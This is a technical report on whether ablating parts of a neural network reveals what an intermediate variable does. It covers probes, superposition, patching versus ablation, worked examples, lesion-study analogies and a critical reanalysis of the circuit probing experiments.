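# Does ablating part of a neural network show what an intermediate variable does?

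## Background: networks, intermediate variables and ablation

Ablation is an experimental method in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher disables part of a network, runs it again on the same inputs and compares the new outputs with the old. Researchers are usually less interested in the part itself than in some quantity it seems to compute. Suppose a language model stops matching verbs to their subjects when a researcher switches off a hundred of its neurons. Those neurons may have worked out whether the subject was singular or plural, and the model may rely on this to pick the verb. But the errors could also come from losing something else the neurons did.

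### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, or logit, for each token that might come next. Every input token starts out as a vector, its embedding, which then goes through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention block, consisting of several attention heads, followed by an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron). The blocks don't replace the vector. Each one reads it, computes an output vector of the same length and adds that output on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers around this running total, which they call the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,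 write it as a recursion. With $r_i$ for the stream after layer $i$ at one token position,

$$r_i = r_{i-1} + \mathrm{attn}_i + \mathrm{mlp}_i$$

where $r_0$ is the embedding. A last matrix converts the final stream into logits.

An attention head moves information between tokens by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and the block's output is the sum of their outputs, so we can speak of a single head's contribution. An MLP block works on each token position separately. It computes one number for each neuron, multiplies that neuron's fixed output vector by the number, and adds the result to the stream.

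A network's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, such as a neuron's value, a head's output or the residual stream. In this report, a component is any unit that a researcher can intervene on, whether a head, an MLP block, a neuron or a set of weights.

Each component's output is a term in a sum, so one can ablate the component by removing that term, but the effects are hard to isolate because every later component reads the sum. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it, so any later layer may use it. They also note that the stream is crowded. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions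 by a hundred to one. The network also rescales the stream before each block, so removing one term slightly changes the size of all the others as later blocks read them.

### Intermediate variables

An intermediate variable is a quantity that a model is thought to compute between input and output. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) gives the example "the keys to the cabinet are". To prefer "are" to "is", a model has to follow "keys" and ignore the nearer noun, "cabinet". A natural guess is that the model computes the subject's number, in this case plural, before it predicts the verb. Subject number is only one of many variables that affect the next word, and nobody can write down the full algorithm that uses it.

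Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113) for whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112. A model could do this in at least two ways. With a = 20 and b = 5, it could square both numbers to get 400 and 25, which leave remainders of 61 and 25, and subtract to get 36. Or it could multiply a + b = 25 by a − b = 15 to get 375, which also leaves a remainder of 36. Both methods give the same answer for every input because a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), so checking the model's answers can't show which one it uses. The methods differ only in their intermediate variables, which are a² and −b² in the first and a + b and a − b in the second.

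### Why decoding a variable is not enough

The obvious way to look for such a variable is to predict it from the activations. A researcher collects activation vectors from many inputs, labels each one with the variable's value (singular or plural, say) and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. A linear probe has the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + c)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $c$ are learned parameters, and $g$ turns $Wh + c$ into a prediction. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the record and shortcomings of the method, which was by then already a standard tool for language models.

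High probe accuracy shows that the variable can be worked out from the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the variable, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns. Low accuracy may mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

A probe can decode a variable that the model does not use. Lepori and colleagues trained a model to compute a² + b modulo 113, which does not involve b², and then probed it for b². From early in training, both linear and nonlinear probes decoded b² with 100% accuracy. With a separate causal test, they found no point in training at which b² affected the model's answers. The model has to represent b, and each value of b produces different activations, so the probe can compute b² itself by learning which square goes with each value.

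More powerful probes make this problem worse. In another of their models, trained on two related tasks, only the nonlinear probe decoded a variable that the task at hand did not require. Hewitt and Liang had earlier shown that probes can score well even on control tasks with random labels, a result that *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites as a reason not to read too much into probes.

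Correlations in the data can also make a probe appear to detect a concept that the representation does not contain. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested a probe on representations that lacked the concept in question. When the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. Accuracy rose as the researchers strengthened the correlation, because the probe was using the main-task feature instead. Similarly, if the nearest noun always has the same number as the subject in the training sentences, a probe for subject number may be detecting the number of the nearest noun.

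Researchers therefore intervene on the network's internal variables. In an introduction to causal methods, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab point out that neural networks are unusually well suited to this because they are deterministic and every part can be inspected. Researchers can run the same sentence through a network twice, change a single internal value the second time, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. The Stanford researchers write $M_{Y \leftarrow y}$ for the model $M$ with the internal variables $Y$ forced to the value $y$. That value might be zero, a perturbed version of the original, or the value $Y$ took on another input, which is called an interchange intervention.

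### Masks, circuits and two ways to ablate

A subnetwork is a chosen subset of a network's weights or components. Researchers often specify one with a binary mask, which has a one for each item in the subnetwork and a zero for each item outside it. For weights $\theta$ and mask $m$, the entry-by-entry product $\theta \odot m$ keeps the subnetwork and deletes the rest, while the inverted mask, $\theta \odot (1 - m)$, does the reverse. Lepori and colleagues train a mask while keeping the weights frozen, so the search can only select from what the network already has. Their mask works on whole neurons, which they define as columns of the weight matrices in both attention and MLP blocks.

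Researchers call a subnetwork a circuit when they claim that it carries out a particular behaviour or computation. They can test the claim by disabling the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears, or by disabling everything else to see whether it remains. Arora and colleagues ran both tests for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weights model. Their circuits consisted of MLP neurons, each counted separately at each token position. When they left about 200 of these running and held the other MLP neurons at their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. Disabling the 200 instead removed nearly all of that preference.

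Ablation means disabling a component or subnetwork by changing either weights or activations. An edit to the weights applies to every input and every token position until someone undoes it. Overwriting activations happens during a run and leaves the weights unchanged, so it can be limited to the last word of one sentence. It also requires the researcher to choose what value to write in place of the old one, a choice that is only implicit when weights are deleted.

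Deleting weights and overwriting activations sometimes have the same effect. For example, deleting a neuron's output weights in an MLP block has exactly the same effect as setting its activation to zero everywhere. But deleting a few of the weights that determine which tokens an attention head reads from changes where the head reads without removing any vector from the residual stream, and no single overwritten value reproduces that change.

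### The word "only"

After Lepori and colleagues find a circuit for a variable z, they ablate it by inverting the mask. They describe this as equivalent to asking how the output would change if the model did not compute z in that block, "assuming that the circuit is *only* causally implicated in computing z". They add that this assumption is unlikely to be completely true, because neurons are typically polysemantic.

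A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If researchers disable such a neuron to see what the model does without cat detection, some of the change in output will come from losing the neuron's response to cars.

For several years the leading explanation was superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in networks small enough to understand fully. On this explanation, a network can represent more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions if few of them are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a pigeonhole argument to note that features cannot each have their own neuron if there are more features than neurons.

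An example with three features and two neurons shows how this affects an ablation. The features are the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which sit 120 degrees apart in a plane. Later parts of the network read a feature by taking the dot product with its direction and setting negative results to zero. If only the first feature is present, its reading is 1, and the other two come out at −0.5 and count as zero. This works well as long as the features rarely occur together. Suppose an experimenter sets the first neuron to zero to remove the first feature. This removes it, but also weakens the other two. The second feature becomes (0, 0.87), so its reading drops from 1 to 0.75, and the third feature's reading drops by the same amount.

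Polysemanticity doesn't require superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways it can arise, the simplest being when features are perfectly distinct but don't align with individual neurons. For example, two features along the diagonals of a two-neuron space don't interfere with each other, but both neurons respond to both features, so ablating either neuron damages both features.

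In late 2026, researchers began to dispute how common polysemantic neurons are. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic evidence. He audited "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. From these preliminary audits, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining few percent are not yet understood. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also find that most neurons in a related model have a single dominant function, though they acknowledge that some are truly polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the stream and found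 that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons per token a model needs to keep its predictions nearly intact. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. This shows how widely computation is spread across neurons rather than how many functions each neuron has. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) does not expect superposition in those neurons, but does expect something like it in the residual stream, where many ablations take place.

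If the optimists are right, this supports ablating MLP neurons, but less strongly than it seems to. Ablating a neuron disables both of its poles, and the counts provide little evidence about attention heads. A neuron can also have a single function by these standards and still fail the condition that Lepori and colleagues set. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the token "John" in two unrelated settings, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about who wrote the Gospel of John. Its output is very clean, but switching it off to test the model's recall of facts about the Gospels would also interfere with its recall of facts about hacking tools. A neuron that marked plural nouns in general would have a similar problem. It would count as clean, but it would carry the number of every noun in the sentence, whether or not that noun was the subject.

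According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised a related worry that one may make sense of some of what a neuron does, but that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee. The word "only" requires that complete picture. Lepori and colleagues offer two grounds for thinking that the condition holds well enough. Earlier work suggested that sparse circuits may be surprisingly monosemantic, and their own search penalises every neuron that the mask keeps, which pushes it towards small circuits. A small circuit does have fewer neurons that could be doing a second job. But the search penalises each neuron equally, however many jobs it does.

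## Stating the counterfactual, and what ablation must assume to answer it

Getting from an ablation to a claim about what the model would do without a variable z takes four assumptions. The word "only" covers one of them, and the other three usually go unstated. Those three are easier to see once the question is precise, because people word it in at least three ways that have different answers.

### Three questions that sound alike

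A neural network already has the form of a structural causal model, in which each variable has a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. In a network, the variables are activations, and the weights determine the mechanisms. Forcing a variable to a constant overrides its mechanism and leaves all the other mechanisms unchanged. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, calls this a hard intervention.

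An input and an intervention together determine the value of every variable in the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates this with a tiny network in which a positive output means "true". On the input [0, 1], the network computes hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94 and outputs −1.2, which means "false". Setting the first hidden value to 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which means "true".

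Now take a component K that seems to compute z. A researcher might want to know any of these:

- What does the model output on input x if we overwrite K's output with some value k?
- What does it output if it does not compute z?
- What does it output if z has a different value, z′?

Running the ablated network answers only the question about overwriting K. In the previous section's notation, the answer is $M_{K \leftarrow k}(x)$, which does not contain z. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) indirectly makes the same point. Its formal description of an ablation study needs a high-level model with only an input, an output and a binary variable for whatever the researcher ablated. That model has no variable for subject number. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which writes ablation with do(·), the standard causal notation for forcing a value, mentions an earlier suggestion that ablation is a gold standard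 of evidence in interpretability, which is a fair description of ablation as evidence about K.

To ask about a different value of z, we need a second causal model whose variables are the quantities the network supposedly computes. If that model includes subject number, we can set it to plural, change nothing else and see which verb follows.

"Not computing z" is harder to pin down. A variable in a causal model always has some value, and subject number has two, neither of which means "absent". So the researcher has to decide what later components should receive instead, perhaps something midway between singular and plural. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes an evidence standard for claims about how models explain themselves, keeps the two operations apart. If a unit vector $v$ carries the variable in an activation vector $h$, then

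$$\text{erase: } h \leftarrow h - \langle h, v\rangle\, v \qquad \text{replace: } h \leftarrow h + (\langle h', v\rangle - \langle h, v\rangle)\, v$$

where $h'$ is the activation vector on a run in which the variable has the other value. Erasing sets the part of $h$ along $v$ to zero, and someone has to argue that zero means "no information". Replacing writes in a number that the network itself produced.

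"Not computing z" can also mean never having learned to compute it. A model that never learned to compute subject number might have found another route to the right verb during training, and ablating a trained model cannot show whether it would have.

### A worked example

Suppose K outputs three numbers. Two of them, z and w, are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The third, c, is always 1. Another component supplies v = 4, and the network's output is

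$$y = c\,(2z + w + v)$$

On an input with z = w = 1, the output is 7. Here is what different interventions on K do to it.

| Intervention | c, z, w afterwards | Output | What the number tells us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | What happens if K outputs zeros |
| Mean ablation | 1, 0, 0 | 4 | What happens if K outputs its average |
| Removing z alone | 1, 0, 1 | 5 | What happens if z is not computed |
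| Flipping z alone | 1, −1, 1 | 3 | What happens if z is −1 |
| Resampling | 1, and z and w from another input | 7, 5, 3 or 1 | What happens if K responds to that other input |

Removing z alone lowers the output by 2 points, but zero ablation lowers it by 7. Of the extra 5 points, 1 comes from losing w and 4 from losing the contribution of v, which belongs to a component that was not ablated. Zero ablation blocks v because it removes the constant c, which carries no information about the input but which v needs to affect the output. Mean ablation keeps c, and so keeps v's contribution, but it still removes w along with z.

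Resampling gives the correct values on some draws, but one has to know which draws those are. A source input with z = −1 and w = 1 gives an output of 3, which is the correct value for flipping z because nothing else changed. A source input with z = 1 and w = −1 gives an output of 5. This equals the value for removing z, but only by coincidence, because the draw flips w and leaves z unchanged.

Mean ablation on a single input can overstate or understate z's effect. If the base input has z = 1 and w = −1, the output starts at 5 and mean ablation lowers it by 1, while removing z alone lowers it by 2 as before. With w = 1, mean ablation lowers the output by 3, so averaging over the two inputs gives the correct drop of 2. Averaging doesn't correct zero ablation. For inputs with z = −1, removing z *raises* the output by 2, but zero ablation lowers it by 3 or by 1, so even the sign is wrong.

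The value of 5 for removing z depends on the output being linear in z, so that setting z to 0 gives the midpoint between the outputs for +1 and −1. If a later component only checked whether z was positive, it would treat 0 the same as −1, and removing z would have the same effect as flipping it to −1.

### Four assumptions and the errors they hide

The first assumption is that K computes z. If K instead carries the number of the nearest noun, the researcher will mistakenly attribute its effect to subject number. If K has nothing to do with agreement, a researcher who sees no effect may conclude that the model doesn't use subject number, even though the ablation didn't remove it. If K holds only part of z, the researcher will underestimate z's importance.

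K must also compute nothing besides z, a condition Lepori and colleagues state. If K computes something else too, ablating it usually overstates z's effect, because most researchers measure damage, such as lost accuracy, and removing a component that computes two useful variables does more damage than losing z alone. The example shows an exception, since removing both z and w hides part of z's effect when w pushes the output the opposite way.

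Next, the model must have no other source of z. Suppose the other component supplies 4 + z instead of 4. The output for z = w = 1 is then 8, and a model with no z anywhere would output 5, a drop of 3. Removing z from K alone gives 6, a drop of 2. A second source of z therefore makes z look less important than it is, and the error grows if later components compensate for the loss of K. Lepori and colleagues limit their counterfactual to a single block, so it has an answer even if another block also computes z. A reader who applies that answer to the whole model can still underestimate the importance of z.

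The last assumption is that the replacement is neutral for the rest of the model, so that later components work as they would if only z were missing. Setting c to zero badly violates this assumption. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that the change in behaviour should not be explainable as a mere perturbation away from the training data. A replacement that disrupts later components in other ways makes z look too important. The replacement can also make z look less important than it is, by still supplying it. This happens when the source input in the example has z = 1, because resampling then restores the value it was meant to remove.

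A researcher who finds a large effect should therefore worry most about what else K does and about the replacement value, while one who finds no effect should check whether K holds z and whether z is available elsewhere. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, describes a similar trade-off in neuroscience. Silencing tissue beyond the target area inflates the impairment, while sparing part of the target can leave enough of it working to hide its role. In a network, both errors can occur in one experiment and cancel, so a moderate effect that matches the researcher's expectation also needs checking.

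### Where this sits in causal theory

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward set out the conditions an ideal intervention on X must meet to show whether X affects Y. It must change X, override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be independent of any other causes of Y. If X is K's output, overwriting that output meets these conditions, because the researcher picks the value and nothing else in the network changes except as a result. If X is z, overwriting K's output doesn't meet them, because it also changes w and c, which have their own routes to the network's output. Such an intervention is usually called "fat-handed".

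An intervention on z is fat-handed only if it changes another variable by some route other than z. If z helps determine a later variable, that variable should change when z does, and the change is part of z's effect. To tell such effects from side effects, a researcher needs a view of how z relates to the model's other variables, which an ablation doesn't provide.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims into Judea Pearl's three levels. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. At the level of association, some activations predict refusal, which shows that refusal can be decoded from them. At the level of intervention, overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses on the prompts tested. At the level of counterfactuals, the question is whether, in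 a single run where a prompt got past the model's defences, different activations would have made the model refuse. Evidence from one level does not justify claims at the next. They place ablation at the level of intervention, but treat the claim that a component was *necessary* for an output as counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened on that input without the component.

For claims about K this seems too strict. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with K overwritten and see exactly what would have happened, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient the drug and withhold it on the same day. Joshi and colleagues reply, in effect, that a counterfactual also needs a structural model specifying what stays fixed, and that patching alone doesn't provide one. But a deterministic network is itself such a model for its own components, and the only outside factors are the prompt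 and any random seed. Their objection is much stronger for claims about z. Nobody has a full causal model relating subject number to everything else GPT-2 computes, so nobody can say precisely what to hold fixed when subject number is removed. They also note that an intervention can change both a variable and how the rest of the network processes it, which is the problem with c.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure is rough because a language model did the initial annotation, under human oversight, and because the result depends on giving verbs such as "encodes" their strongest ordinary meaning.

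Neuroscientists met these problems much earlier, in lesion studies. In essays from around 1960, collected in *Concepts and Mechanisms of Perception* (1974), Gregory compared the method to removing parts from a radio. Taking out a resistor may make the radio howl, but it doesn't follow that the resistor's function was to suppress howling. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and then silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug. This severely impaired the skill, although rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed could still perform it when tested five to ten days later. One rat underwent both procedures and showed the same contrast. In zebra finches, silencing an area called Nif severely disrupted the song within minutes, yet birds with Nif destroyed sang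 almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Recordings suggested that losing Nif's input disrupted HVC, a downstream area that generates the song's timing, and that the song came back as HVC's activity recovered. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* draws on such findings to separate areas that supply the content of a behaviour from areas that merely allow others to work. Nif played roughly the part that c plays in the example. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing neurons in monkey visual cortex also destabilised the responses of neighbours outside the target, suppressing some and boosting others. An ablated network resembles the freshly silenced brain more than the recovered one, because its weights stay frozen and it has no chance to recover.

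### Why deleting a component and patching it can disagree

Activation patching overwrites a component's output with the value it takes on another input. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that patching and ablation can disagree in a simple additive model that has no noise or self-repair. Researchers often treat the two methods as tests of the same thing, and tend to suspect noise or self-repair when the results disagree.

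In the model, several components each add a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a coefficient $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the input. A linear readout turns the sum into a score, and the sign of the score is the model's decision. Let $\beta_i$ be the amount that component $i$ adds to the score per unit of its coefficient. Take a receiver input B, and a donor input A on which the correct decision is the opposite one. Then

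$$\text{patching } i \text{ moves the score by } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)], \qquad \text{ablating } i \text{ moves it by } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B).$$

Patching depends on the contrast between the two inputs, while ablation depends on the level at B alone. Neither quantity bounds the other.

In the simplest case of Khemais's construction, two components each contribute 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, for total scores of 2 and −1. Patching either component's value from A into the run on B gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating either one in the run on B leaves −0.5, which does not. Both measurements are correct, but a researcher who only patched would call each component sufficient to control the decision, while one who only ablated would call each dispensable.

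The formula also shows that the effect of an ablation depends on where zero falls in the model's code for a variable. Suppose a component writes 1 for plural and 0 for singular. Ablating it on singular sentences changes nothing, though patching in a plural value would change the verb. If the component instead wrote +1 for plural and −1 for singular, which carries the same information, ablating it would have half the effect of patching in the opposite value.

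Another of Khemais's results suggests that, for a single component, this disagreement comes from the value the researcher writes in, although he presents it as a difference between editing weights and patching activations. Deleting a direction from any one component's output weights has exactly the same effect as deleting it from the component's activation, as with a single neuron. In tests on five small transformers, the two differed by at most 0.000008 logits, against typical scores of about 4 to 8. The disagreement arises because deletion writes in zero along some direction, while patching writes in the donor's value. A researcher who overwrites activations with zeros will therefore see the same disagreement.

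The disagreement also appeared in a trained network. Each prompt listed three key-value pairs and then asked for the value of one key, giving either the key itself or a scrambled stand-in that the network had to translate back. Patching the first MLP block's output with its value from the other format flipped 85% of answers. Ablating the weights that feed the same site left 57% of answers correct. Khemais attributes the gap to the difference between contrast and level. But his edits remove only the main directions along which activations differ between formats, so some of the remaining accuracy may come from information they missed. In 99.3% of cases, the ablated network gave either the correct value or, as expected from a failure to translate, the value it would have found by taking the stand-in at face value. It could therefore still look up values.

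Perfectly removing a two-valued variable can leave accuracy at 50%, with all the errors in one class. Khemais considers pairs of inputs that need opposite decisions, with scores $g_A > 0$ and $g_B < 0$. If an ablation removes the whole difference between them symmetrically, both scores become their average, $(g_A + g_B)/2$, so the network makes the same decision for both inputs and gets exactly one right. A model that lost subject number might use a plural verb every time, and its accuracy on a test set made up mostly of plural subjects would barely fall.

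How much a researcher ablates can change which prompt format appears vulnerable. In one of Khemais's networks, ablating a single attention head made the model misread 93% of prompts that gave the key itself, while it still answered 96% of the stand-in prompts correctly. When he also ablated the MLP block in the same layer, the model misread 98% of the stand-in prompts and answered nearly all the others correctly.

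The additive model rules out such a reversal when both ablations meet its conditions for a collapse. Real networks also depart from the model, because ablating a head changes what the MLP block in its layer computes. Khemais measured the size of such interactions for 39 combinations of ablated components. The larger the interaction, the worse the additive model predicted the ablated network's answers, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cutoff that cleanly separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations failed to do so across all 39. The measure can therefore rank ablations by how far to trust the additive model's predictions, but it can't establish that the prediction for any particular ablation is good.

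Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, find a related problem within patching. One can run the model on a clean input and insert a component's value from a corrupted input (noising), or run it on the corrupted input and restore the component's clean value (denoising). Resample ablation is a form of noising. The two methods can differ even in aaversion of the worked example where the output is just c × v and both numbers vary with the input. If the clean input gives c = 1 and v = 4, and the corrupted input gives c = 0 and v = 0, then noising c lowers the output from 4 to 0, but denoising c leaves it at 0 because v is still 0. So c scores 4 by noising and 0 by denoising, and the difference is an interaction between c and the rest of the model.

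Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that this interaction vanishes when the effects of the component and of everything that bypasses it add up. Otherwise its size is limited by how far the change of input moves the component, how far it moves the rest, and how curved the later computation is. Their measurements fit this. For subject-verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ in a single word, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For a task in which the model must identify which of two people receives something, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15 when the corrupted prompts used different names. Scores for single heads also failed to predict the effect of ablating several together. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 attention heads reduced performance on that task less than ablating only the 26 heads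 of its known circuit.

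## Finding a subnetwork for a variable and ablating it: the circuit probing experiments

So far we have taken the component K as given, but in practice someone has to find it, and how they find it affects what else it is likely to compute. Circuit probing, which Lepori and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches a transformer for neurons that compute a chosen variable and then ablates them. It is no longer a leading method, and three of the four experiments in their paper used one-layer models. But Lepori and colleagues state the counterfactual question explicitly, and because they used small arithmetic models, we can check whether they answered it by ablating the neurons.

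### How the search works

A block that computes a variable z should produce similar outputs for inputs with the same z and different outputs otherwise. To look for subject number, a researcher labels a few thousand sentence openings as singular or plural and records what the block adds to the residual stream at the last token. A block rarely computes only one variable, so these outputs won't fall neatly into two groups. The researcher therefore searches for a subset of the block's neurons whose outputs do separate into singular and plural.

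The model's weights stay frozen. Each neuron $n$ gets one trainable number $s_n$, and the search multiplies the neuron's weights by $\sigma(\beta s_n)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. During training $\beta$ rises to 200, which pushes the multipliers towards 0 or 1. After training, the search keeps the neurons with positive $s_n$ and drops the rest. Lepori, Pavlick and Serre (2023) released the software for this search as *NeuroSurgeon*, which also offers masks with randomly sampled entries and a simple baseline that deletes the smallest weights.

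Training minimises the sum of a clustering term and a sparsity penalty. The clustering term depends on the following share for each input $i$:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; z_j = z_i} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(i,k)}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ measures how closely the masked block's outputs on inputs $i$ and $j$ point in the same direction. The loss falls as outputs move closer to others with the same label and away from outputs with different labels. The penalty is $\lambda \sum_n \sigma(\beta s_n)$.

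To test the circuit, Lepori and colleagues first pick one of its output vectors at random for each value of z, then give every held-out output the label of the nearest picked vector. If the circuit computes z, this crude classifier should be accurate. Finally, they invert the mask to remove the circuit and see how the model behaves without it.

The search and the nearest-neighbour test both examine the circuit with the rest of its block switched off. The ablation instead removes the circuit and leaves the rest of the block running. The training loss doesn't measure what the rest of the block can still do, so a mask can score very well and still include neurons needed to compute other variables.

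### Circuits that fill half a block

The first experiment tested whether the model described earlier, which computes a² − b² modulo 113, squares the numbers or multiplies a + b by a − b. The nearest-neighbour test gave 99% for a² and −b², and 1% for a + b and a − b. Ablating the a² circuit cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 0.8%, and ablating the −b² circuit cut it to 0.9%. The search returned empty circuits for a + b and a − b, so ablating them removed nothing and accuracy stayed at 100%.

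The circuits for a² and −b² contain 53.3% and 53.5% of the parameters, which must mean the parameters of the attention block alone. Lepori and colleagues locate both variables in that block, which has 65,536 weights at this model's size, while the MLP block has 131,072. A circuit inside attention can't contain 53% of the two blocks' combined weights. The percentages add up to 106.8%, so the circuits share at least 6.8% of the attention block's weights. If each circuit's weights were picked at random, the expected overlap would be about 28.5%.

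So ablating the circuit for a² also removes part of the circuit for −b². Three years earlier, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) had trained and inverted masks on frozen networks in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, and cautioned that inverting a mask is "limited to analyzing entirely disjoint weights".

We can't tell from the accuracy figures how much the overlap matters. Suppose an ablation removed a² perfectly and left −b² intact. The model would have to guess a², and since every nonzero square comes from two values of a, its best guess would be right 2 times in 113, or 1.8% of the time. A model that answered at random would be right 0.9% of the time, so the two accuracies would differ by only about one percentage point. Checking whether the wrong answers still change correctly when b changes would be more informative.

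The circuits are also too large for us to ablate an equally large set of neurons outside the circuit as an obvious control, because less than 47% of the block is left.

Size also weakens the argument that small circuits are unlikely to do a second job, because the evidence for it came from much smaller circuits in image networks. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) started from a single feature, such as one filter's response to an image, and removed connections while trying to keep that response unchanged. For one filter in AlexNet, 13 of the 12,864 preceding kernels (small blocks of weights), or about 0.1%, were enough to reproduce its activity closely. They also split features that respond to unrelated things into separate subcircuits, such as one for terriers and one for metal objects. The AlexNet filter's circuit was so small that it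 provides little evidence about a circuit that takes up half an attention block.

The conclusion that the model computes a² and b² is still well supported, mostly by other evidence. The nearest-neighbour scores clearly distinguish the two methods. In a transfer test, the trained model learned a² modulo 113 faster than a freshly initialised model did, and learned a + b more slowly, as one would expect if it already represented squares.

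### Two tasks with one variable in common

In the second experiment, Lepori and colleagues trained one model on two tasks, which makes it possible to measure the side effects of ablation. Each input contains a token that marks which task to do, followed by three numbers, a, b and c. Task 1 requires a mod 29 and b mod 31, while Task 2 requires a mod 29 and c mod 23. Removing b mod 31 should make the model fail Task 1 but not affect Task 2, which doesn't use b, so any drop in Task 2 accuracy is a side effect.

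| Circuit ablated | Accuracy left on Task 1 | Accuracy left on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a mod 29, found using Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| a mod 29, found using Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| b mod 31, needed only for Task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| c mod 23, needed only for Task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the model computes the two unshared variables in a modular way, since ablating either circuit hurts its own task far more than the other. The comparison supports some separation, but it also shows large side effects. One can estimate their size even though the intact model's accuracies do not appear alongside these results.

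The paper's tests with boundless distributed alignment search (DAS) give a rough lower bound on the model's intact accuracy. DAS replaces a variable's value inside the model and checks whether the answer changes to match. It succeeded 93% to 94% of the time, which would be hard to achieve if the model solved ordinary inputs much less often. If intact accuracy was between 93% and 100%, ablating the circuit for b lowered accuracy on Task 2 by about 65 to 72 percentage points, nearly three quarters of the drop on Task 1. Ablating the circuit for c lowered accuracy on Task 1 by about 45 to 52 points, a little over half of the drop on Task 2. Since neither task uses the other's variable, all of this cross-task damage is a side effect.

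Ablating the complete circuits would probably have done even more damage. In an attention block, the query, key and value weights determine where each head reads and what it copies, and an output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. The circuits for b and c were mostly distinct in the query, key and value weights but overlapped almost completely in the output matrix, so Lepori and colleagues ablated only the part of each circuit in the query, key and value weights.

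The output matrix shows how the search can select a shared neuron. When the mask for b runs alone, the output matrix receives only what the kept neurons send it, so its own neurons appear to serve b. The same neurons appear to serve c when the mask for c runs alone, but in the intact model they serve both. The two circuits overlapped less at the level of heads, where one head mainly handled b and another mainly handled c, though each circuit extended beyond a single head.

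Inverting a mask can work much better than this. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate input and output units for each pair. In a recurrent network, inverting the mask for one pair left 2% accuracy on that pair and 100% on the other. In a feedforward network, the figures were 20% and 94%. The tasks in circuit probing overlap more than these two additions, because they share a variable and the position from which the answer is read.

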